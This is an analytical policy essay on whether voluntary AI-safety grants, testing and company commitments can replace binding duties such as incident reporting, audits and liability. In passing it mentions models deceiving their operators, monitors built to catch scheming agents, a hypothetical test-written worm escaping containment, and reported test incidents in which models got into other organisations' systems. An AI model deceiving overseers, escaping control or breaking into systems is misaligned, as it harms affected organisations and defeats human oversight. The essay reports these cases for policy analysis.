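# Whether funded safety initiatives can substitute for binding accountability duties for AI developers

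## Safety funding, binding duties and what substitution would mean

AI developers, charitable foundations and governments fund research grants, outside testing, training courses and free computing time to make artificial intelligence safer. Developers also make public promises about how they will build and release their systems. New laws in the European Union and three American states require, or will soon require, frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) to disclose how they manage severe risks and to tell an authority when something goes badly wrong. The question is whether a state with plenty of voluntary effort could do without these legal duties.

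Suppose a frontier developer gives $20 million a year to university groups that study how AI models come to deceive the people running them. The same company lobbies against a bill that would oblige it to notify a state agency when it catches one of its own models doing this. Its executives argue that the grants buy more safety than the notices would, and they may well be right. Still, the two do not deliver the same thing. The grants might yield, some years from now, a method of detecting deception that every developer can use. A notice would tell one agency about one event this week. Whether the company has offered the public a replacement for the law, or something good of a different kind, depends on what legislators wanted the law to do. (The company is imaginary, and real ones do not line up so neatly. When California took up a reporting bill in 2025, the California Assembly Privacy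 and Consumer Protection Committee counted Anthropic, a frontier developer, among its supporters and two industry groups among its opponents.)

### Contributions and duties

A contribution is help that no court or agency could have forced the giver to provide. Money is the plainest form. In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, opened a centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that it is backed by $55 million in donations and capital. In-kind support is non-monetary help, such as computing credits, staff time or access to a model. Some developers have let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examine models before release, though Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that they can stop whenever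 they like. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it. Leading developers made several such commitments to the White House in July 2023.

New York and Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the state's cost of administering its new AI law, and a company that refuses to pay faces penalties. Because payment is compulsory, this levy counts as a binding duty rather than a voluntary contribution.

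A binding duty is an obligation that a public authority or an injured person can enforce. Such duties include reporting, audits and disclosure, and violations can carry penalties. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer must notify a state office within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and although the developer pays the auditor, it may not make the fee depend on what the auditor finds. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for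 up to $1 million per violation.

Liability, the obligation to pay for harm one has caused, is the oldest of the four and needs no AI statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of company researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm during testing. The worm escapes the test environment and damages property around the world. If the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, the property owners may be able to make it pay.

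A voluntary commitment can become a binding duty. All three state laws require a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", its own written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company departs from its plan. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force even without a statute, because American judges look to industry standards when they decide what reasonable care would have been. Judges can also require more than the industry's usual practice. The paper cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common at the time, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost for lack of it, and the court found a breach of the duty of care.

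### The four jobs of accountability

"Accountability" is a loose word, and it can mean little more than a wish that companies would behave. Rost borrows a tighter account from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which has three conditions: outsiders can observe what the company did, a competent body can make it justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. Van der Merwe and colleagues come at the matter from incentives, and list safety rules laid down in advance, penalties for breaking them, and damages if harm follows. Neither list quite covers the ground. There is no place among Bovens's conditions for the person who got hurt, and penalties and damages achieve little if nobody finds out what happened. Between them they give four jobs:

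1. Independent checking: someone whom the company does not control examines its systems and its conduct.
2. Informing: facts about dangers and accidents reach an authority, soon enough for it to act.
3. Deterring: carelessness costs a company enough that taking care is the cheaper course.
4. Compensating: injured people receive money for what they have lost.

The duties overlap in the jobs they do. An auditor checks the developer, and the audit summary that the developer must publish also informs the public. Penalties and liability both deter. Only liability compensates victims, and the new state laws add no new route to compensation. In California and Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and Illinois will pay whatever it collects into a fund of the Attorney General's office. Legislators in New York and Illinois expressly declined to create a private right of action,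 so victims cannot sue over a breach of the Act itself. People injured by a frontier model have to rely on ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs), which all three statutes leave unchanged. Anyone who claims that a donation replaces "the law" therefore needs to specify which law and which of its jobs they mean.

### A test for substitution

A funded safety initiative substitutes for a binding duty only if it achieves what the duty would, even among the firms least willing to take part, for as long as the risk lasts.

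Grants can be more valuable than a reporting duty without substituting for it. The imaginary company's $20 million in grants might prevent more harm than its incident reports would, but the state agency would still know nothing about its incidents. A legislature could reasonably prefer the grants, but it would be giving up information in exchange for research and should defend the choice on those terms.

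The least willing firms matter because good conduct by one developer does not make up for bad conduct by another. If four developers let in outside testers and a fifth refuses, the fifth remains unchecked. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that when one company skimps on precautions, its competitors have less reason to keep spending on theirs. Legislators in California and New York gave a related reason for acting. They found that the major developers had already adopted risk frameworks voluntarily but, in the words of the California Legislature, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

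Binding duties also have gaps, so a fair comparison would set a promise against a duty as legislators enacted it. In all three state Acts, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the main penalty clause applies only to large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but owe nothing under that clause, so for such a firm a duty differs from a promise less than it appears to.

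A developer can decide on its own to stop cooperating with a testing institute. Laws can also end. California's Act does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, and a legislature can repeal a law it has passed. A company bound by the law can lobby for either change but cannot make it alone.

A contribution that meets all three conditions is a full substitute. A partial substitute does one job but not the others, or covers only firms that choose to join. For example, testers who examine a willing developer's models have checked that developer, even if its rivals are not tested. A temporary substitute does the job until a law replaces it or the goodwill behind it runs out. Published company frameworks were arguably a temporary substitute in California before 2026, when they became compulsory for large developers.

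Substitutes for a duty can be distinguished from complements, which make the duty work better, by asking whether they would become more or less useful if the duty were removed. A substitute would become more useful and a complement less. The Binghamton centre will help the state office that administers the RAISE Act review companies' safety frameworks. This work complements the Act, because without it New York would have no compulsory frameworks to review. But the centre could still evaluate AI systems without the Act, so that part of its work is a possible substitute. The distinction also applies between laws. Van der Merwe and colleagues call tort liability a desirable complement to regulation but an inadequate substitute for it, though they allow that it can fill the gap until regulation exists.

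### Duties in force or enacted by December 2026

All three state laws apply to developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for companies above the $500 million revenue threshold. Each concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from human control. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold. As Kierans and colleagues explain, a model is presumed under Article 51 to have the high-impact capabilities that mark "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

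| Law | Who it covers | Start date | Maximum penalty for breach of the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models, with further duties for models that pose systemic risk | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation (large developers) |
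| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one (large developers) |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one (large developers) |

The European dates come from Article 113 of the regulation as the EU adopted it in 2024, and the ceiling comes from Article 101. California's start date comes from a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and New York's comes from the New York State Senate's online edition of the state code. The American ceilings are low for companies of this size because $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the European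 ceiling rises with turnover.

On 10 November 2026, New York opened a portal where large developers must register under its Act. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead her office's enforcement of the law. *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the three state laws together as a "de facto national standard" for safety and incident reporting by the most advanced developers.

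### The case on each side

The case for relying on contributions starts with the fact that a legislature can require only those tests that somebody has already worked out how to run, and working them out takes research money. California's legislators, for example, took the published risk framework, which the leading developers had devised for themselves, and made it compulsory. Rost, who rates voluntary commitments harshly, grants that these companies have invested more in safety than any law required. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, writes that officials usually know less about the technology than the firms they oversee, and that it changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. He still concludes that the law should start with compulsory transparency. Statutes can also be narrow. Under the three state Acts, the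 theft of a model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned, is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. A law may also achieve less than a willing partner does. On accountability, Rost rates the UK institute, which has no statute behind it, "adequate" and the EU AI Act only "strained", partly because just three of the 27 member states had designated both of their required national authorities by early 2025. These are one analyst's ratings, but they count against the view that only binding rules work.

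The case for binding duties rests on companies that would rather not take part. A developer that contributes voluntarily decides how much to give, what outsiders may examine and when to stop, and one with something to hide will limit what outsiders can see. A company that has fallen behind its rivals has the most to gain from skipping a test or keeping quiet about an accident, and contributions from other companies do not change that incentive. Rost rates voluntary commitments "failing" on accountability because developers choose what to disclose and no outside body can make them justify their decisions or impose consequences. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, he described the alternative as allowing a few actors to "evade accountability and push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people". A research grant, however large, does not move those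 costs back to the company that caused them. Supporters of duties can accept nearly everything the other side says about the value of research, since the three state Acts do not limit how much of it a developer can fund.

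## Paying for safety research and independent testing

A developer that pays for outside safety research can decide how much control to keep over it. It can give through an industry association it belongs to, as with the AI Safety Fund, or give the money to a government institute and let officials pick the projects, as with the Alignment Project. OpenAI has a part in both, and the charity that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, also makes its own grants.

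### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Several philanthropic donors joined them, and the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial commitments at over $10 million. Most of the money was for new ways of evaluating models and for red teaming, in which testers probe a model for harmful capabilities. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies.

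Earlier that year the four companies had promised the White House they would make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. The Forum described the fund as "an important part of fulfilling this commitment", so the companies were already counting research money towards a promise about outside scrutiny.

The AI Safety Fund's first grants, in April 2024, went to researchers it had approached. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for work on models that companies had already deployed. That excluded testing models before release, when a bad result could still stop the release. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that 11 of more than 100 applicants shared over $5 million in the second round. One grantee, Apollo Research, received money to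 build monitors that catch AI agents scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their users did not set. Another, SecureBio, is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

By then the Forum was managing the fund directly, after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The donors' own association now ran the fund, though nothing public suggests that they had pushed Meridian out. No law required the Forum to find another outside manager. By contrast, the Illinois Act's ban on financial ties between auditor and developer would still apply if an audit firm closed. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects". The companies can decide whether to refill the fund after that.

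The Alignment Project puts a public body between the donors and the researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The project pays for alignment research, meaning research on how to build AI that does what people intend and stays under their control. The total had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the total, about a fifth.

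The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, after expert reviewers and a moderation board had assessed the full proposals. The institute's *How to apply* page allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decision. OpenAI denies any influence on selection, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's grant as extra money for projects that reviewers had already vetted. The timetable supports this, since the institute had planned to make its decisions in November 2025 and OpenAI joined the following February.

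The projects are mostly basic research. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford team is trying to make the results of AI training easier to predict. This work may matter a great deal in ten years, but it does not show whether a particular company's next model is safe to release.

The UK AI Security Institute pays grantees monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones, so it can stop paying for a project that stalls. It can also stop the whole programme. In February 2026 the British technology ministry (DSIT) promised a second round for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By mid-August the institute's *The Alignment Project* page said a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic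 grants.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, with no deadline, to health research and "AI resilience", its name for work on reducing the risks of AI. In March 2026 it promised to grant at least $1 billion over the following year, according to an Associated Press report, WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. The $1 billion includes early spending towards the $25 billion, according to the foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*.

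Only part of the $1 billion is for safety, since it also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes. By early June 2026 the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 13 per cent of the $1 billion (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). These grants cover four areas: defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, model safety, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba, the Foundation's head of AI resilience, did not say how much each would receive, but an even split would give model safety about $33 million.

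Actual payments have been smaller. In 2024, the latest year with public tax data, the non-profit gave out about $7.6 million. The Observer found two safety grants in that total: $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, cautioned in the Associated Press report that tax forms capture the charity's work poorly. The larger payments that followed were not for safety. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million for 208 community organisations in December 2025, then another $9.5 million, mainly for health projects and local journalism.

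The Foundation chooses who receives its grants, and most of its wealth is a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion. If it paid a group to test OpenAI's models and the group found a flaw serious enough to delay a product, the finding could reduce the value of the shares that fund the grants. The Foundation's staff might still gladly publish the finding, but the group would be working for a part-owner of the company it was testing. Audit rules usually try to prevent this kind of conflict.

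### How large the sums are

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), AI risk researchers Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie put the capital spending of top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion. The first two rows of the table compare sums from 2025 with that range. For the OpenAI Foundation, the table uses the value of its stake in OpenAI, which is accumulated wealth rather than a year's spending, so the percentages in the lower half are not comparable with those above.

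| Contribution | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second round: $5 million from all donors | One company's capital spending, $19–100 billion | 5 ÷ 19,000 = 0.026%; 5 ÷ 100,000 = 0.005% |
| Alignment Project at launch: £15 million (about $20 million) from all funders | One company's capital spending, $19–100 billion | 20 ÷ 19,000 = 0.11%; 20 ÷ 100,000 = 0.02% |
| OpenAI Foundation, promise of March 2026: $1 billion for all causes | Its stake in OpenAI, $130 billion | 1 ÷ 130 = 0.77% |
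| OpenAI Foundation, resilience grants in preparation: $130 million | Its stake in OpenAI, $130 billion | 0.13 ÷ 130 = 0.1% |

The table makes the companies in the top two rows look more generous than they are, because it compares gifts from many donors with one firm's spending. But it also leaves out what developers spend on their own safety teams, which may be far more. A small sum can still pay for good research, since a good idea in mathematics can cost very little. Still, sums of this size are too small to change how a company weighs safety against speed. Governments have begun to give more. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the two countries committed C$300 million in September 2026 to LawZero, a safety non-profit that also holds an Alignment Project grant. That is several times the Alignment Project's whole budget.

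Some support for safety research comes as computing rather than money. Amazon Web Services supplies computing to Alignment Project grantees, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, for safety work on open-weight models, which anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). A researcher who finds something embarrassing in such a model might lose her credits, but she would still have the model. If the model is closed, meaning it runs only on the developer's computers, the company can also end her access to it.

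### Why companies will not pay for enough research on their own

The best argument for safety funding is that the knowledge it produces is useful to everyone, including the funder's rivals. Suppose $30 million of research would yield a reliable way to catch deceptive models, and each of five developers would avoid $10 million in damages by using it. Together they would save $50 million, so the research is worth doing, but no single developer would spend $30 million to save $10 million.

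Liability does not solve this. Even if courts make every company pay in full for the harm its own models cause, each company has a reason to spend only up to $10 million, because the other $40 million in savings would go to its rivals. Competition does not solve it either, because once the method is public, the firm that paid for it has no advantage over the firms that did not. That firm could keep the method secret or sell licences, but then some of the developers who most need it might go without. Compulsory audits do not pay for new methods either. Contributions can therefore pay for shared methods that the legal duties would leave underfunded.

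OpenAI makes a related case for paying outsiders. It argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. Today's main safety methods may also fail on more capable systems, and it would then help to have people who had been working on other methods.

Some evidence suggests that companies' own research leaves gaps. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers by five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4 per cent of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters that arise once people are using a system, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. The university figure was only slightly higher, at 6 per cent, so independence from the companies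 is evidently not enough to close the gaps. (An AI model helped to sort the papers, so small differences between the percentages are unreliable.) The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a donor to the AI Safety Fund, helped to pay for the study, which shows that philanthropic money can support work that criticises the companies.

If each developer gains from safety research funded by others, each would rather leave the funding to them. Some give anyway, perhaps for their reputation or because their staff care about the subject. But the shared-knowledge argument supports a compulsory levy or public spending at least as well as it supports voluntary donations.

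### What a grant does not obtain

Research and auditing are different jobs. Could grants to independent testers nevertheless make the yearly audits in the Illinois Act unnecessary?

A grant can pay a tester's salary, but it doesn't oblige a developer to give the tester access. If a university team funded by the AI Safety Fund asks for records of how a company's model behaved in private tests, the company can refuse, and the team has nobody to appeal to. Strauss and colleagues point out that only developers hold the records of how people use their models, along with their internal incident reports and test results. Outsiders typically work through restricted access, and companies that partner with academics often require them to get approval before publishing. The AI Safety Fund did undertake to make the results of its grants public, which guards against a funder burying a finding but doesn't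 stop a developer from setting conditions on access. Developers have also promised to admit outside evaluators, but those promises are separate from the grants, and grant recipients cannot enforce them.

One advantage of grants is that testers funded by them do not depend on developers in the way that commercial testers do, unless the grants come from those same developers. Much testing is a service that developers buy. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reported that Alice, which red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, had raised $140 million from investors, about 14 times the original size of the AI Safety Fund. Alice may be scrupulous, and a developer that wants to find its own flaws has every reason to hire a good tester, but a firm in this business still depends on the companies whose models it examines.

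### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this dependence can matter. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants chose and paid their auditors. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and they reported the results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

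Their sample contained 473 plants. They left 240 under the old rules and changed three things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $960), roughly the cost of a thorough audit.
- Independent experts repeated the measurements for a random 20 per cent of audit visits.

In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000.

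Under the old rules, the audits were almost useless. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself. The independent experts found only 19 per cent in that range, and their readings were generally much higher. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped the measurements altogether.

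With the new arrangement, the share of readings just under the limit fell to 39 per cent, compared with 14 per cent when the experts checked, so there was still a good deal of misreporting, but much less than before. The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, organic pollution in their waste water averaged around 150 milligrams per litre, compared with around 300 at the rest. Because the researchers changed all three features together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

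The same project also tested more frequent inspections. In half of a larger sample of plants, Duflo and colleagues raised the average from 1.4 to 3.1 inspections a year. The regulator issued more than twice as many citations to these plants, but it imposed costly penalties only slightly more often, and in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a sanction. Extra checking may achieve little if nobody acts on the findings.

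Two features of the experiment bear on whether grants can replace audits. First, a court order already required the audits, so the researchers could change who chose and paid the auditor without having to persuade any plant to accept one. Second, the order did not guarantee an audit, let alone an honest one. In 2010 only 70 per cent of plants in the new scheme and 64 per cent of the others submitted an audit, and many of the rest went unpunished, although the regulator had the power to close them.

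### A pooled fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to agree to something like the Gujarat arrangement. Each company would pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. On their figures, that spending ranges from $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would pay between $9.5 million and $50 million. The lowest payment would be nearly as much as the total that donors first committed to the AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would run the new fund, and the fund, not the companies, would select and pay the assessors. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to move on after a set period.

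The Gujarat result supports the central idea of stopping companies from choosing and paying the people who judge them. Other parts of the experiment are harder to apply to AI. Random assignment suits hundreds of textile plants better than a handful of frontier developers, whose models few organisations can test. Experts in Gujarat could also return to the same chimney within days and repeat the measurement, but two competent teams might disagree about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, with no agreed measurement to settle the matter. Koivula and Tlaie call for clear assessment standards, and developing them is a good use of research grants. The gain might also be smaller, since Duflo and colleagues expected less misreporting at the largest plants because their auditors are big, mostly non-profit institutions with reputations to protect.

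The more serious difficulty is that the proposal does not require companies to take part. A developer could decline to join, leave after a bad report, or pay its share but restrict what the assessors see. Koivula and Tlaie want to penalise companies that retaliate against assessors, but a voluntary fund has few penalties available, and expelling a company would end both its payments and its assessments. The fund's independence would also need better protection than the AI Safety Fund had. Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's management of that fund as a precedent, but their article appeared the month after Meridian announced that it was closing.

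If the fund replaced compulsory audits, it would cover only companies that chose to take part, and only for as long as they chose to. It looks much better as an addition to those audits. Under the Illinois Act the developer hires and pays its auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat. The Act limits fees and financial ties, but that may not be enough to keep the auditor honest, because even without a special clause in the contract, the auditor knows that a harsh report may lose it next year's business. Gujarat had safeguards too. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet they still misreported.

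A pool that chose and paid the auditors would weaken that incentive, and the statute would keep every large developer in the scheme. Duflo and colleagues recommended much the same for Gujarat: the regulator should assign the auditors, charge the plants to fill the pool, and treat non-payment as an offence. They funded the experiment itself with money from research funders, so donations can pay for such a system, at least for a couple of years, where the law already requires the audits.

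## Voluntary safety commitments and how far companies have kept them

The Gujarat plants hired auditors under a court order, but frontier developers have made their safety promises voluntarily. They have promised to let outsiders examine their models, protect the models from theft, publish what the models can do and stop them from breaking into other people's computers. These promises partly overlap with the new state laws, which would add much less if every company kept its promises. It therefore matters how far companies keep them and how outsiders could tell.

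### How a public promise is meant to work

No court will fine a company merely for breaking a voluntary commitment, so concern for its reputation is supposed to make the company keep its word. The company announces what it will do, and outsiders check whether it follows through. If it does not, customers, staff and officials trust it less, and some of them go elsewhere.

Suppose a developer has promised to guard its model weights, which costs $40 million a year to do properly, and would lose $200 million in contracts if the public found out it had not done so. A developer that cared only about money would keep the promise as long as the chance of exposure was above one in five, since a fifth of $200 million is $40 million. If the chance were one in twenty, it would save $40 million by breaking the promise and expect to lose only $10 million. If nobody outside the company can see how it guards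 the weights, the expected loss is zero, however much the company values its reputation.

Reputational damage can be a substantial sanction. In this example, it costs the company 200 times the maximum penalty California can seek for a single violation. But it works only where outsiders can observe the company's conduct, and the company controls most of what they observe. Legislators face a similar problem because undetected offences aren't fined either, but they can require reports and audits.

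### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, report what their models can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer.

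In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies against the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and made 480 judgements in total. For each judgement, they used only evidence the company itself had made public by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, journalism and other people's analysis.

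The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only that July, came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, took the top six places with at least 60 per cent each.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, and the other 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. This commitment had three indicators: security practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

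A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which does not prove that the company broke it. A company may guard its model weights well but keep its methods secret to avoid helping thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some commitments were also a poor fit for several signatories, which hardly develop models and may have few weights to protect.

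The share of promises that companies kept could therefore be much higher than half. It could also be lower, because a "yes" relies on what the company reports about itself, and some of the indicators are easy to satisfy. One is whether the company advances AI safety research, and most AI companies can point to a paper. The underlying promise was also vague. The companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what would break that commitment.

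The scores measure how much an outsider can see. Almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, researchers who went through hundreds of documents could confirm about half of what they looked for, and almost none of it on weight security. Reputation could hardly have enforced the promise on weight security when outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept it. The White House had set up no way to monitor any of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing, companies should report what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. The second part is harder, but it matters because a company that was already testing its models in June 2023 changed nothing by promising in July to test them.

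The commitments also had a gap in scope. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company some way behind the leaders could have signed it without the commitments applying to its next model. The September version closed this gap for later signatories by using the company's own best model as the comparison instead.

The companies wrote that they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The commitments were therefore a temporary substitute for regulation, and citing them as a reason not to regulate contradicts the text. However, nobody withdrew the commitments, and they have outlasted one binding measure. President Biden's executive order on AI, which Wang and colleagues class as mandatory, came after the first commitments, and President Trump rescinded it in 2025.

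### When competitors keep going

A company can also change a promise before it has to break it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Under a February 2026 rewrite, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer under *The end of voluntary pauses*.

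The new condition reflects the difficulty of pausing alone. If the more careful of two evenly matched leading developers stops for six months and its rival does not, the less careful company will have the most capable model in the world, and the careful one will have less money and less influence over how the industry behaves. On this reasoning, a lone pause can leave everyone less safe than no pause.

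The reasoning is respectable, but it removes most of the promise's force. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing. A pledge that applies only when the company has a significant lead doesn't cover that case, and the company itself judges whether its lead is significant. Every other developer can reason in the same way, so all of them might prefer a general pause to a race and still not pause. A rule that binds them all would solve this problem, because no company would fall behind its rivals by obeying it, so Anthropic's reason for weakening its promise is a fairly good argument for a law.

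Concern for its reputation may discourage a company from breaking a commitment, but it gives little protection here because Anthropic changed its commitment openly. The state laws also protect less than one might expect. They penalize a company for departing from its published framework but do not stop it from writing a weaker one.

Anthropic's revised policy now relies on published Risk Reports, which outsiders can check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of them, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A modest promise that outsiders can verify may be worth more than a bold one that the company would have dropped under pressure, but reporting a danger does not pause development.

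### The White House accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

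Each company promised four "layers" of control. The middle column below follows the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

| Layer | What each company promised | What remains for the company to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and what result is bad enough to stop a release |
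| Internal team | To empower a team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems get fixed | Whom the team answers to, and how quickly a fix must come |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent organisation assess whether the controls work as intended | Which organisation, what it may see and what it may publish |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems get fixed | Whether anyone outside the company ever reads the reports |

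The clause about hacking is the most definite because it commits signatories to a result. If a signatory's model breaks into a hospital's network, everyone can see that the company has failed. Most of the other clauses commit signatories only to having procedures, and a company can have a procedure that achieves very little.

The third layer comes closest to a legal audit, but it is weaker than it sounds. The auditor must determine whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed. The auditors in Gujarat, despite their faults, could measure pollution against a legal limit. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and work out standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they adopted no common testing method and that the government will not appoint a common auditor. They also set no qualifications for auditors. An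 article by Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO* carries the subheadline "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, although her firm sells AI assurance and she therefore has an interest in the answer.

Unlike the audit duty in Illinois, the accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". In September it had no deadline either, so a company that had done nothing by the following summer could have said it was still working on its commitments.

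The accord mentions regulation in weaker terms than the 2023 commitments, which the companies making them expected to last until regulations took over. The companies behind the 2026 accord wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time, and that they would carry them out whether or not the law required it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions unanswered.

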